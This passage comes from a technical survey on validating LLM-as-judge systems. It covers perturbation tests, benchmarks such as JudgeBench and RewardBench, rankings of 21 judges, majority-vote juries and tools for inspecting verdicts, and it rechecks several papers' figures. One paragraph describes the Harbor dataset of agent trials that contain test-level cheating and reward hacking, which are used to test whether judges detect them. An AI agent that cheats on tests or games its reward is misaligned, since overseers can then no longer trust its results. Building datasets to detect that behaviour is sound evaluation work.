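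The finding that layout matters more than wording also depends on the benchmark. Judges did worse on layout tests than on paraphrases in HarmBench and PERSUADE, but on FORTRESS they averaged 78.3% on layout and 57.5% on paraphrases. The PERSUADE result reverses when measured by the judges' average error, which was 0.95 points on paraphrased essays and 0.83 on essays with altered layout.

Differences between tests may also partly reflect the choice of responses, and not just the edits. On HarmBench, Llama 4 Maverick matched the expected verdict in only 38% of cases on unedited responses, worse than a coin toss, but in 93% when the harness added extra spaces. Extra spaces are unlikely to have helped that much. The tests may have used different responses, some of them harder or with doubtful labels.

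A team can avoid most of these problems by using the same items in every test and recording the judge's verdict on each original. It can then calculate stability and responsiveness directly. The harness can also use a judge's verdicts on the original responses as the expected ones if the dataset has no "expected" column. It saves these verdicts in a file for later runs, so the team needs a separate file for each judge. Otherwise the harness would compare the second judge's verdicts with the first judge's.

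The agent tests also have a selection problem. If the verifier is switched on, the harness keeps a violation only when the verifier detects it, and by default it keeps a good transcript only when the verifier passes it. This filtering is most likely to remove the cases that confuse language models, which makes the judges look better. People also edited 14 of the 16 transcripts in one agent test. The edits probably made the transcripts better test cases, but the results don't show how well the automatic pipeline works on its own.

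### BabelJudge

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) gets labels in a simpler way. It takes a good answer, damages it, and asks a pairwise judge which version is better. The judge should choose the undamaged answer. A short program makes the edits, so they are free and don't need a second model. It cuts off the end of the answer, shuffles its sentences, changes its numbers, removes names, or adds repeated sentences. Adding repeated sentences tests for verbosity bias because it makes the worse answer longer.

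The judge sees each pair in both orders. BabelJudge then combines the results into one score:

score = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × order consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|) × verbosity penalty

Accuracy is the share of non-tied verdicts that favor the undamaged answer. Order consistency is 1 minus the flip rate. Position bias is the undamaged answer's win rate when it comes first minus its win rate when it comes second. If there are no ties, this is twice the measure in the section on label-free tests.

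KC tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B on ten answers in each of four languages. With five kinds of damage, two levels of severity and two orders, the test produced 200 verdicts per language.

| Language | Accuracy | Order consistency | Position bias | Preferred the padded answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | +0.070 | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | +0.090 | 25.0% | 0.714 |
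| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | −0.040 | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | −0.080 | 17.5% | 0.550 |

The judge did clearly worse in Swahili on accuracy and order consistency, and both figures are more informative than the combined score. Hindi has the best score even though the judge chose padded answers most often in that language. The verbosity penalty applies only when a judge chooses the padded answer more than half the time, so it did not affect any of the four scores.

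From Hindi to Swahili, accuracy falls by 17.5 points and the combined score by 16.4, which doesn't support KC's argument that accuracy understates the difference between languages. (KC gives a gap of 23 points, but 23% is the relative drop.) KC also says that the judge was effectively tossing a coin in Swahili when the order changed, but the judge chose the undamaged answer in 66% of the verdicts that weren't ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

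Some of the labels may be wrong too. The program finds names to remove mainly by looking for capitalized words, but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters. If it finds nothing to remove, the two answers are identical and the right verdict is a tie. The same happens when the program tries to change the numbers in an answer that has none. With only ten answers per language, a few such cases could noticeably change the results. The ten answers also differ between languages, so some of the gap could come from harder questions.

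BabelJudge can also damage an agent transcript in nine ways, such as changing the value passed to a tool, inventing a tool call, removing a step or stopping the transcript halfway. One of the nine adds redundant steps to find judges that prefer longer transcripts. The paper describes separate measures for invented tool calls and wrong values but reports no results for them, and its sample tasks are hand-made. This part of the tool is useful as a list of errors to test for, but so far it provides no evidence about any judge.

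BabelJudge's task is easier than the transcript team's because it is pairwise. The judge gets the intact answer alongside the damaged one and can find a changed number by comparing them. A pointwise judge gets only the damaged version and has to detect the wrong number through recall or reasoning.

### Who decides whether an edit matters

RAND uses a language model and optional human review to decide whether an edit changes the meaning, while BabelJudge relies on the type of edit. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues left the decision to people. They used one model family to edit scientific claims, another to check the edits, and a third group of models as judges. Three annotators then compared the two versions of each claim, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either went beyond the evidence.

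The annotators confirmed that 246 of 288 generated edits meant to overstate the claim did so. They confirmed only 26 of the 45 edits in which the generator restated a single observation as a general rule. In the rest, they usually saw no real change in the claim.

The final test included only 96 of the 190 edits that were meant to be neutral. Annotators confirmed 96 of the 98 edits that changed formatting, formality or clause order. The other 92 edits made claims longer, and the researchers excluded all of them because the annotators disagreed too often. The generator had at first padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Filtering out these phrases helped, but annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description changed the claim.

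RAND's length tests rely on a language model to expand each response without adding anything that matters. If a judge changes its verdict on a longer version, the cause may be verbosity bias or new content that the model added. This affects how far a team can trust the tests.

Each judge gave a graded score, and Chen and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the neutral edits. Without this step, a judge that changed its verdicts erratically would look responsive to the edits. The table shows how often the seven judges changed their verdict after each kind of edit.

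| Edit | Effect on the claim | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Covers more | 44.5% |
| Extend to a neighbouring field | Covers more | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | More certain | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | Covers more | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Covers more | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | More certain | 23.5% |
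| Remove a hedge such as "may" | More certain | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | None | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | None | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | None | 2.9% |

On average, the judges responded to 38.3% of edits that made a claim broader and 26.2% of edits that made it sound more certain. All seven judges responded more often to the broader claims, although the difference was close to zero for one. The paper's abstract also says that asking a model to be accurate increases one kind of overstatement and reduces the other, but the paper later says that the experiment needed to test this had not been run.

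Stability was a poor guide to which judge was best. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 97.9% of neutral edits, tied for the highest of the seven judges, but responded to only 9.3% of meaningful edits, the lowest. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less stable, at 91.7%, but responded to 56.1% of meaningful edits.

These figures apply to one rubric about scientific claims, and a judge that overlooks a missing "may" could still be good at spotting dangerous instructions. Whether an edit should change the verdict also depends on the rubric. More formal wording, for example, should affect a verdict about tone but not one about harm. A team therefore has to decide again which edits are neutral for each new rubric.

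### Whether synthetic edits resemble real errors

RAND's essay results suggest that synthetic items can be much easier to score than real ones. The four judges were off by an average of 0.34 points on essays that a model wrote to deserve a particular score, and by 0.83 on unedited student essays. GPT-4o gave 24 of 31 synthetic essays exactly the intended score and missed the other seven by one point. Errors in the human scores may explain part of the difference. The validation judge had also removed synthetic essays that didn't clearly deserve their score, and real essays don't go through such a filter.

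BabelJudge has a similar limitation. KC chose edits that reliably make an answer worse, and acknowledges that they don't cover subtler faults such as a fluent but invented detail. The test can identify a clearly unsuitable judge, such as one that misses a scrambled answer, but a judge that passes may still miss a well-written false answer.

Real outputs also differ in several ways at once, which single edits can't reproduce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human-verified labels to audit judges that decide whether responses to adversarial attacks are harmful. It argues that the usual ways of validating a judge don't account for how much these responses vary. Each model has its own style, attacks can distort the output, and some scenarios are more ambiguous than others. A judge might handle each of these differences alone but fail when they occur together.

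The alternative is to collect real failures and label them. Harbor, a platform for agent benchmarks, hosts a set of 1,000 agent trials for testing whether judges can detect cheating, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and refusals. It contains 469 trials with cheating at the level of the test software, 373 with reward hacking within the task, 4 refusals and 154 clean trials. These are complete trials, so they avoid the mismatch between edited messages and old tool results. But four refusals are far too few to estimate how many a judge would miss. Synthetic edits help here because they can produce as many examples of a rare behaviour as the team wants.

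The transcript team can check how realistic its edits are by comparing them with the 20 real violations it already has. Judge A caught 14 of those, or 70%. If it catches 95 of 100 inserted violations, the inserted ones are probably too easy. The team could then study the six real violations that judge A missed and write new edits that hide violations in the same way, for example by spreading the instructions over several turns.

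## Comparing many judges on shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark includes both the items to judge and the correct verdicts, so a team can compare many judges without labelling anything itself. The comparison is useful only if the benchmark's definition of a correct verdict is similar to the team's own, and the main benchmarks use different definitions.

| Benchmark | Size | What makes an answer the right one | Score from coin tosses |
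|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Votes on answers to 80 questions | A person preferred it | 50%, leaving out ties |
| LLMBar | 419 pairs | It follows the instruction | 50% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Mixed: better model, correct code, proper refusal | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | It is factually or logically correct | 25%, because each pair counts only if the judge gets it right in both orders |
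| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | Depends on the domain | 25% |

### Where the labels come from

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was designed to test reward models, which developers train to score responses and then use to train chatbots. It can also be used to test LLM judges. Many of the chat pairs contain one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Alpaca 7B, and people checked the labels. The reasoning pairs contain correct code or maths and a faulty version. In most of the safety pairs the right answer is a refusal, but in 250 of them the question is harmless despite its alarming words, and the right answer is to help.

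RewardBench also contains all 419 pairs from LLMBar, so a good result on both benchmarks is partly the same result counted twice. In 319 of these pairs, the worse answer is designed to fool a judge, for example by responding fluently to a slightly different request.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) designed *JudgeBench* so that its labels wouldn't depend on taste. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so style offers few clues about which is right. An automatic checker and GPT-4o-mini had to agree on whether each answer was right.

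This design is hardest for the model that wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of a second set built from its own answers, which was also slightly harder for GPT-4o. Judges were also about as accurate at judging the pairs as at solving the problems themselves. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. JudgeBench therefore largely tests problem solving, which may matter little for recognizing a harmful reply.

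*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives judges four responses to each prompt, only one of which is right. The exception is the Ties domain, where several answers are equally good and the judge should rate them all above the wrong ones. Programs check whether a response follows precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". The researchers verified every maths and safety item by hand.

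The factuality labels rely mostly on language models. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, and the researchers then discarded the roughly 30% of items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about the most accurate response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on factuality when tested as a judge, even though it should have agreed with every remaining label. This is probably because the benchmark used a different prompt or output format from the filter.

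### What the code runs

RewardBench's open code gives a reward model each of two responses separately and records a win if the correct one scores higher. A different script, for LLM judges, shuffles the order of the two responses.

JudgeBench runs the judge twice on each pair, with the order swapped. The right answer has to win at least once and never lose, so two ties or two contradictory verdicts count as an error. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt as no better than random guessing. But a judge that tossed a coin in each order would get both right only 25% of the time, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0. If the judge never declares a tie:

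share right in both orders = average accuracy − flip rate / 2

In the large study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B got 66.4% of JudgeBench right with one verdict per pair and had a flip rate of 25.3%. It would score about 54% under the official procedure, so scores from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

RewardBench 2 tests an LLM judge in two ways. The judge either picks the best of four responses or rates each from 1 to 10, and Malik and colleagues report the higher result. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain, set aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases for development and averaged three runs, so its results can't be compared directly with the leaderboard.

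### A loader that always puts the right answer first

The code that loads a benchmark can ruin a comparison before any judge runs. According to Norman and colleagues, the standard loader for testing LLM judges on RewardBench puts the right answer first in every pair. The correct label is then always "first". If a judge picks the first answer on a share *a* of the pairs:

observed agreement = a

chance agreement = 1 × a + 0 × (1 − a) = a

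κ = (a − a) / (1 − a) = 0

When the correct answer is always listed first, Cohen's κ is 0 for good and bad judges alike. For a judge that gets every pair right, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Raw agreement is also misleading, because a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues had expected κ to be at most 0.05 on RewardBench because of this fixed order. After they shuffled the answers in each pair, κ ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. Shuffling makes chance agreement about one half, so κ is close to 2 × accuracy − 1.

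### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues compared 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026, using one pairwise prompt and a temperature of 0. About 120,000 of their 541,000 judgments measured agreement with the labels. Most of the rest were repeats of the same pairs or the same pairs with the order swapped.

| Benchmark | Exact match | κ |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.788 to 0.851 | 0.376 to 0.511 |
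| JudgeBench | 0.645 to 0.964 | 0.271 to 0.875 |
| RewardBench | 0.829 to 0.956 | 0.616 to 0.898 |

Exact match is the share of verdicts that agree with the label, leaving out ties. Many judges changed places from one benchmark to the next:

| Judge | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench | Rank on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
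| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18 | 19 | 21 |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest, by 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. The paper also states that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both ranked in the top three on every benchmark, but its table puts Claude Opus 4.6 fourth on RewardBench.

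In the published ranks, JudgeBench and RewardBench have a rank correlation of 0.89, while MT-Bench has a correlation of only about 0.50 with either of them, a pattern the paper doesn't report. Most of the disagreement is therefore between MT-Bench, which is based on human preferences, and the other two, which give more weight to correctness. GPT-4o may also have ranked lower on JudgeBench because the pairs consist of its own answers.

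Random error also explains some of the movement. On MT-Bench, the κ values of the fifth and seventeenth judges differ by only 0.035, and each has a standard error of roughly 0.016. Norman and colleagues calculate that JudgeBench separates the judges 4.5 times more sharply than MT-Bench, based on the range of κ values on each benchmark. But JudgeBench has only 350 items, which makes its κ values much noisier. After accounting for that noise, it separates the judges less than twice as sharply.

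### Ties in MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues call the gap between exact match and κ "kappa deflation." On MT-Bench the gap averages 38.6 points, which they attribute to chance agreement of about one third. But with chance agreement of one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.849 would give a κ of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.77, rather than the reported 0.511.

Ties can account for most of the difference, if κ includes the comparisons that people called a tie. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, drew a sample of 4,000 MT-Bench judgments, of which 900, or 22.5%, were ties. Suppose the share is the same here and a judge never declares a tie. It can then agree with people on at most 77.5% of comparisons. If it picks each slot half the time, chance agreement is 0.3875, so:

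κ = (0.775 × exact match − 0.3875) / 0.6125

| Judge | Exact match | κ from chance agreement alone | κ with 22.5% ties | Reported κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.511 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.440 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.809 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.396 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.376 |

The estimates are close for three of the four judges. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably did better than estimated because it correctly labeled some of the ties. For example, a judge with the same exact-match score that labeled 15% of comparisons as ties, 57% of them correctly, would have a κ of 0.51.

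The low κ values on MT-Bench therefore mostly reflect how judges handle answers that people found equally good. This also affects the ranking, where Claude Sonnet 4 is sixth by exact match but thirteenth by κ. Exact match is more useful for a team that never needs to recognize a tie.

On the other two benchmarks, κ is about 2 × accuracy − 1, so the gap is about equal to the judge's error rate and adds little information.

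JudgeBench has no tied labels, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.964 should give a κ of about 0.93, but the paper reports 0.841. The two numbers would agree if about 5% of its verdicts were ties or unreadable and the researchers counted those as errors in κ but left them out of exact match. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first on JudgeBench by exact match but second to Claude Opus 4.6 by κ.

### Position bias and verbosity

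The paper's most striking example is Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench (0.992) but also the highest position bias (0.192). Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox". However, the position-bias figures don't match the flip rates. Position bias can't normally exceed half the flip rate, but it does for nine of the 17 judges with both measurements, and for four of those it exceeds the full flip rate.

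| Judge | Test-retest | Reported position bias | Flip rate | Half the flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.061 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.019 |

Ties are a possible explanation here too. The paper calculates position bias from the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. If ties stay in the total, an unbiased judge that declares a tie in 10% of comparisons picks the first answer in only 45% of them and appears to have a bias of 0.05. Qwen 3 8B would have to declare ties in at least about 20% of comparisons for this to explain its score. That is possible, but the paper doesn't report tie rates. The two measures also come from separate runs. This could explain a small mismatch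 but is unlikely to explain one this large, because the judge almost never changes its verdict between runs.

If each tie counted as half a win for each slot, Qwen 3 8B's position bias could be at most 0.095 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's at most 0.061, both below the paper's threshold of 0.10 for severe bias. The flip rates still support the underlying point. Swapping the two responses changed Qwen 3 8B's verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs, even though repeated runs almost always gave the same verdict.

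Most judges were more affected by answer order when the questions were harder. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. The rate rose by at least half for ten of the 17 judges, not seven of 16 as the paper states. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, on only about 2% of pairs.

The correlations between length and verdict may be too small to be correct. For 18 of the 21 judges, they are below 0.005. With 2,391 pairs judged in both orders, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.01. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results are not independent, but such small values across judges could also come from a coding error. If the code reversed the length difference when it swapped the answers but did not reverse the verdict, the two orders would cancel out and every judge's correlation would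 be close to 0.

Norman and colleagues promise to release their library when the paper is published, along with the individual verdicts, which would settle most of these questions.

### Judges with their reasoning switched off

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer. Norman and colleagues tried to suppress this so that all the judges worked under similar conditions, but their settings differed by model. They turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4, limited it to 128 tokens (word fragments) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and left it unrestricted for MiniMax M2.7 and gpt-oss-120b.

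This could matter a lot on JudgeBench. When Tan and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini, its accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.6% and then 80.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% in Norman and colleagues' test, barely more than the much older o3-mini at its highest setting, even though o3-mini had to judge each pair correctly in both orders. The ranking is therefore a poor guide for a team that plans to leave reasoning on.

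### Larger and newer judges

A newer model isn't always a better judge. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4-mini had a κ of 0.372, below GPT-4.1-mini's 0.466. OpenAI's larger models did improve, from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. That improvement doesn't show up on MT-Bench, where all three scored between 0.451 and 0.457.

Yang and colleagues examined size and version separately, using four Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The gains from size depended heavily on the dataset:

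| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict (document questions) | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

The largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest on two of the four datasets. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests comparing neighbouring models on the three pairwise datasets. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters remained significant, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. None of the MiniMax updates made a significant difference. The tests could have missed small gains, especially on LLMBar, which has only 419 pairs.

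The smallest Qwen3 model scored below 50% on LLMBar, which is worse than chance and indicates that the deceptive answers misled it. It also changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, accuracy and the rate of these reversals had a correlation of −0.96. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a judge that reverses its verdict on a pair is wrong in one of the two orders.

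Cao and colleagues compared 21 LLM judges' verdicts, some of them from newer models, with the labels on 11,765 pairs from 17 public datasets, including MT-Bench, JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench.

| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 | 71.6% |
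| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,700 | 69.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 72.7% |

Accuracy stopped improving above 27 billion parameters in the Qwen3.5 series, and Kimi K3 beat Qwen3.6 by only about one point despite being 100 times as large. The researchers had used Qwen3.5 27B to screen the pairs, which may have favoured that model and closely related ones. About two-thirds of the labels are human preferences, and Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some older preference datasets to 60–70%, so the best judges may be close to that limit. The comparison doesn't include any GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

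### Juries and correlated errors

A team might hope to get a better judge by combining several votes. This works well only if the votes go wrong on different items. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated (ρ) and used it to predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In their model, each item has its own probability q of a correct vote. If p is the judge's average accuracy, q follows a beta distribution:

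q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is close to 1, nearly every item has a q near 0 or 1, so extra votes only repeat the first. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the model gives these results for three votes:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.70 | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

When Yang and colleagues sampled each judge repeatedly on LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 to 9 points, while the corrected ones were off by less than 1. This was an easy test of the correction, though, because the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes they then predicted.

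Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes had been independent. Debates between judges produced larger changes, but the weaker judge may only have adopted the stronger judge's verdict. Qwen3 4B scored 0.897 on LLMBar after debating with GLM-5.1, which scores 0.900 without debate.

### What a leaderboard position can predict

The best evidence that a benchmark score carries over to other tasks comes from a study of reward models. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, such as maths and coding. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the chosen answers did.

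The scores were much less useful for choosing a reward model to train another model. The trained model's performance levelled off once the reward model scored about 50% on the benchmark. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and performance after training among the top models.

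Cao and colleagues' results suggest why a judge can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. They asked each judge to compare answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail, and estimated how much each quality influenced its overall choice. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of these narrower comparisons. This figure counts only the cases, roughly a fifth, where neither judge's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. The judges differed more in how much weight they gave each quality. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

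The datasets' labels also favor different qualities. Preferred answers tend to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another, so a judge's rank depends partly on whether its priorities match the labels. When Cao and colleagues used 256 labels from each dataset to set new weights, Qwen3.5 9B rose from 66.7% to 70.8%, level with the unadjusted 27-billion-parameter model. The full method is expensive to run because it needs 174 questions per pair. Judges also disagree for reasons other than their priorities. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

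For the transcript team, the safety domain of RewardBench 2 is the closest match, but it doesn't separate strong judges very well. The 21 leading models in the paper all scored between 88% and 97% there. The task is also comparative, so a judge that is too harsh on every response can still do well.

The team can reasonably drop a judge that ranks very low on a relevant benchmark. But it can't work out from a high rank how many violations a judge will miss, because none of these leaderboards reports sensitivity or specificity for the team's rubric.

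## Tools for inspecting and visualising a judge's verdicts

Judge A disagreed with the human labels on 14 of 100 transcripts, and someone has to read those transcripts to find out why. Suppose five of its eight false alarms are refusals that quote the dangerous request, and five of the six violations it missed are in long conversations. The team could then add a line about quotations to the rubric and have the judge read long conversations in parts. If the errors had no such pattern, κ would still be 0.58, but neither change would help. Some correct verdicts are worth reading too, because a judge can flag a real violation for a bad reason, such as the user's swearing.

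Several tools from 2024 make it easier to read a judge's verdicts. Their user studies were small and used judges that are now obsolete, but the studies found habits that can distort any comparison between a judge and people.

### Reading a judge's reasons

LLM Comparator is a Google tool for analysing pairwise verdicts on two models, A and B. The judge usually compares each pair of responses several times, each time giving a short reason and a score from 1.5 (A is much better) to −1.5 (B is much better) (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024). The tool averages the scores and counts an average above 0.3 as a win for A.

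One panel lists the prompts, responses and scores. The other shows a histogram of scores, win rates for each category of prompt, and the judge's reasons, grouped by similarity. To make the groups, a language model reads a sample of the reasons and proposes labels such as "is more concise", and the tool matches each reason to the labels closest in meaning. Users can also look for phrases that are common in only one model's responses, or write their own checks, such as a word count.

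Six Google employees used the tool on their own recent evaluations. One hid the scores and tried to predict them, a quick way to find surprising verdicts. Another read the responses from their new model that had lost to the baseline model's. In one case, the new model had returned only code, while the baseline model had also explained it, and the employee found several similar cases by filtering by category. A third noticed a category with an unusually high win rate, checked the word counts and found some very short, poor responses.

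The study didn't measure whether anyone found the judge's errors, and the tool has no column for human labels. The averages can also mislead, since a score of 0 could mean six ties or three confident votes each way. If half the runs swap the order of the responses, a judge that always picks the first one also averages 0. When the judge favours A in four runs and B in two, the summary of reasons covers only the four, so users have to open the individual ratings to see the reasons for B. The stated reasons may not be the real cause of a verdict, since a judge that chooses by position can still write that its choice is more concise.

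### People change their criteria while grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, presented EvalGen, which helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs. They built it into ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge.
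3. While the candidates run, the user marks outputs as good or bad.
4. EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the user's marks on each criterion and shows a report card, with a confusion matrix for each check.

If "bad" is the positive verdict, EvalGen's measure of agreement is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity:

score = 2 × sensitivity × specificity / (sensitivity + specificity)

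Judge A would score 0.79, and a judge that never flags anything would score 0. The score still doesn't show which kind of error is more common. In a test on 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's checks scored 0.66, catching 73% of the bad descriptions but rejecting 39% of the good ones. On 84 outputs from medical conversations, they scored 0.48, catching only a third of the bad outputs and rejecting 10% of the good ones.

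Nine practitioners used EvalGen to check a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Five of them changed their criteria as they graded. Two at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and argue that people can't fully settle their criteria before they read outputs. The sessions lasted 75 minutes at most, so the criteria might have settled with more time, though the researchers doubt it.

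Written criteria can also hide disagreements. Two participants had the same rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" completely, while the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got a check that looked for the symbol, and its results matched only the second participant's grades.

Because of criteria drift, the transcript team's first-day labels may follow a different standard from later ones. A judge that applies the final rubric correctly would then look wrong on the early transcripts. The team can avoid this by treating the first batch as practice, agreeing on the rubric, and relabelling that batch from scratch.

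When the participants reviewed outputs they hadn't graded, eight of the nine looked mainly at those a check had rejected. Reading rejected outputs finds false alarms but not misses. Judge A's six misses are all among the 78 transcripts it passed, so the team needs to read some of those as well.

### People also change their labels to match the judge

IBM's EvalAssist shows the user's expected verdict next to the judge's. The user writes a criterion with a list of options, and the judge writes an assessment before choosing one. The tool then repeats the judgment with the options in a different order and marks the row in red if the verdict changes (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, *EvalAssist*, 2025). This extends the order-swap test to pointwise judges, which may favour whichever option comes first in the list.

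*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) studied 15 IBM practitioners who ran 131 evaluations with models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral as judges. In 35% of the evaluations, the tool displayed a warning that a verdict had changed with the position of the outputs. Each evaluation covered several outputs, so the share of verdicts that changed may have been lower.

In pointwise tasks, participants' most common change was to make a definition more specific (37% of changes). Some definitions became too specific, such as the criterion that a good summary "described dress worn by Vivien Leigh with details of price and date", which is useless for any other article. Participants also disagreed about whether an "inclusive" office email should mention every culture's holidays or none.

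Some participants changed their expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations. This may have corrected mistakes, and one participant said the judge had been more accurate than they were. But such changes also raise agreement without improving the judge. If a reader accepted judge A's verdict on five of the 14 disputed transcripts, raw agreement would rise from 86% to 91%.

The team should therefore finish labelling before anyone sees the judge's verdicts, and keep the original labels. A second reader can then settle the cases where the label and the verdict differ, without seeing either. Mixing in some transcripts where they agree stops this reader from guessing which ones are in dispute.

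EvalAssist has changed since the study. AI Alliance's *LLM as a Judge Without the Headaches* announced its release as open-source software. According to IBM's *EvalAssist* page, users can now run it on their own computers, generate synthetic edge cases, and export a notebook that applies the criterion to a large dataset. The Python Package Index (PyPI, 2025) lists version 1.0.5, from November 2025.

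### Tuning a judge's prompt

Reading disagreements usually leads to a better prompt, but the team can't then use the same transcripts to show that the new prompt works. Suppose it tests 20 prompts, each right 80% of the time, on the same 25 labelled transcripts. If their errors were independent, luck would raise the best prompt's score to about 93%, or to about 87% with 100 transcripts. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so luck usually adds less than this.

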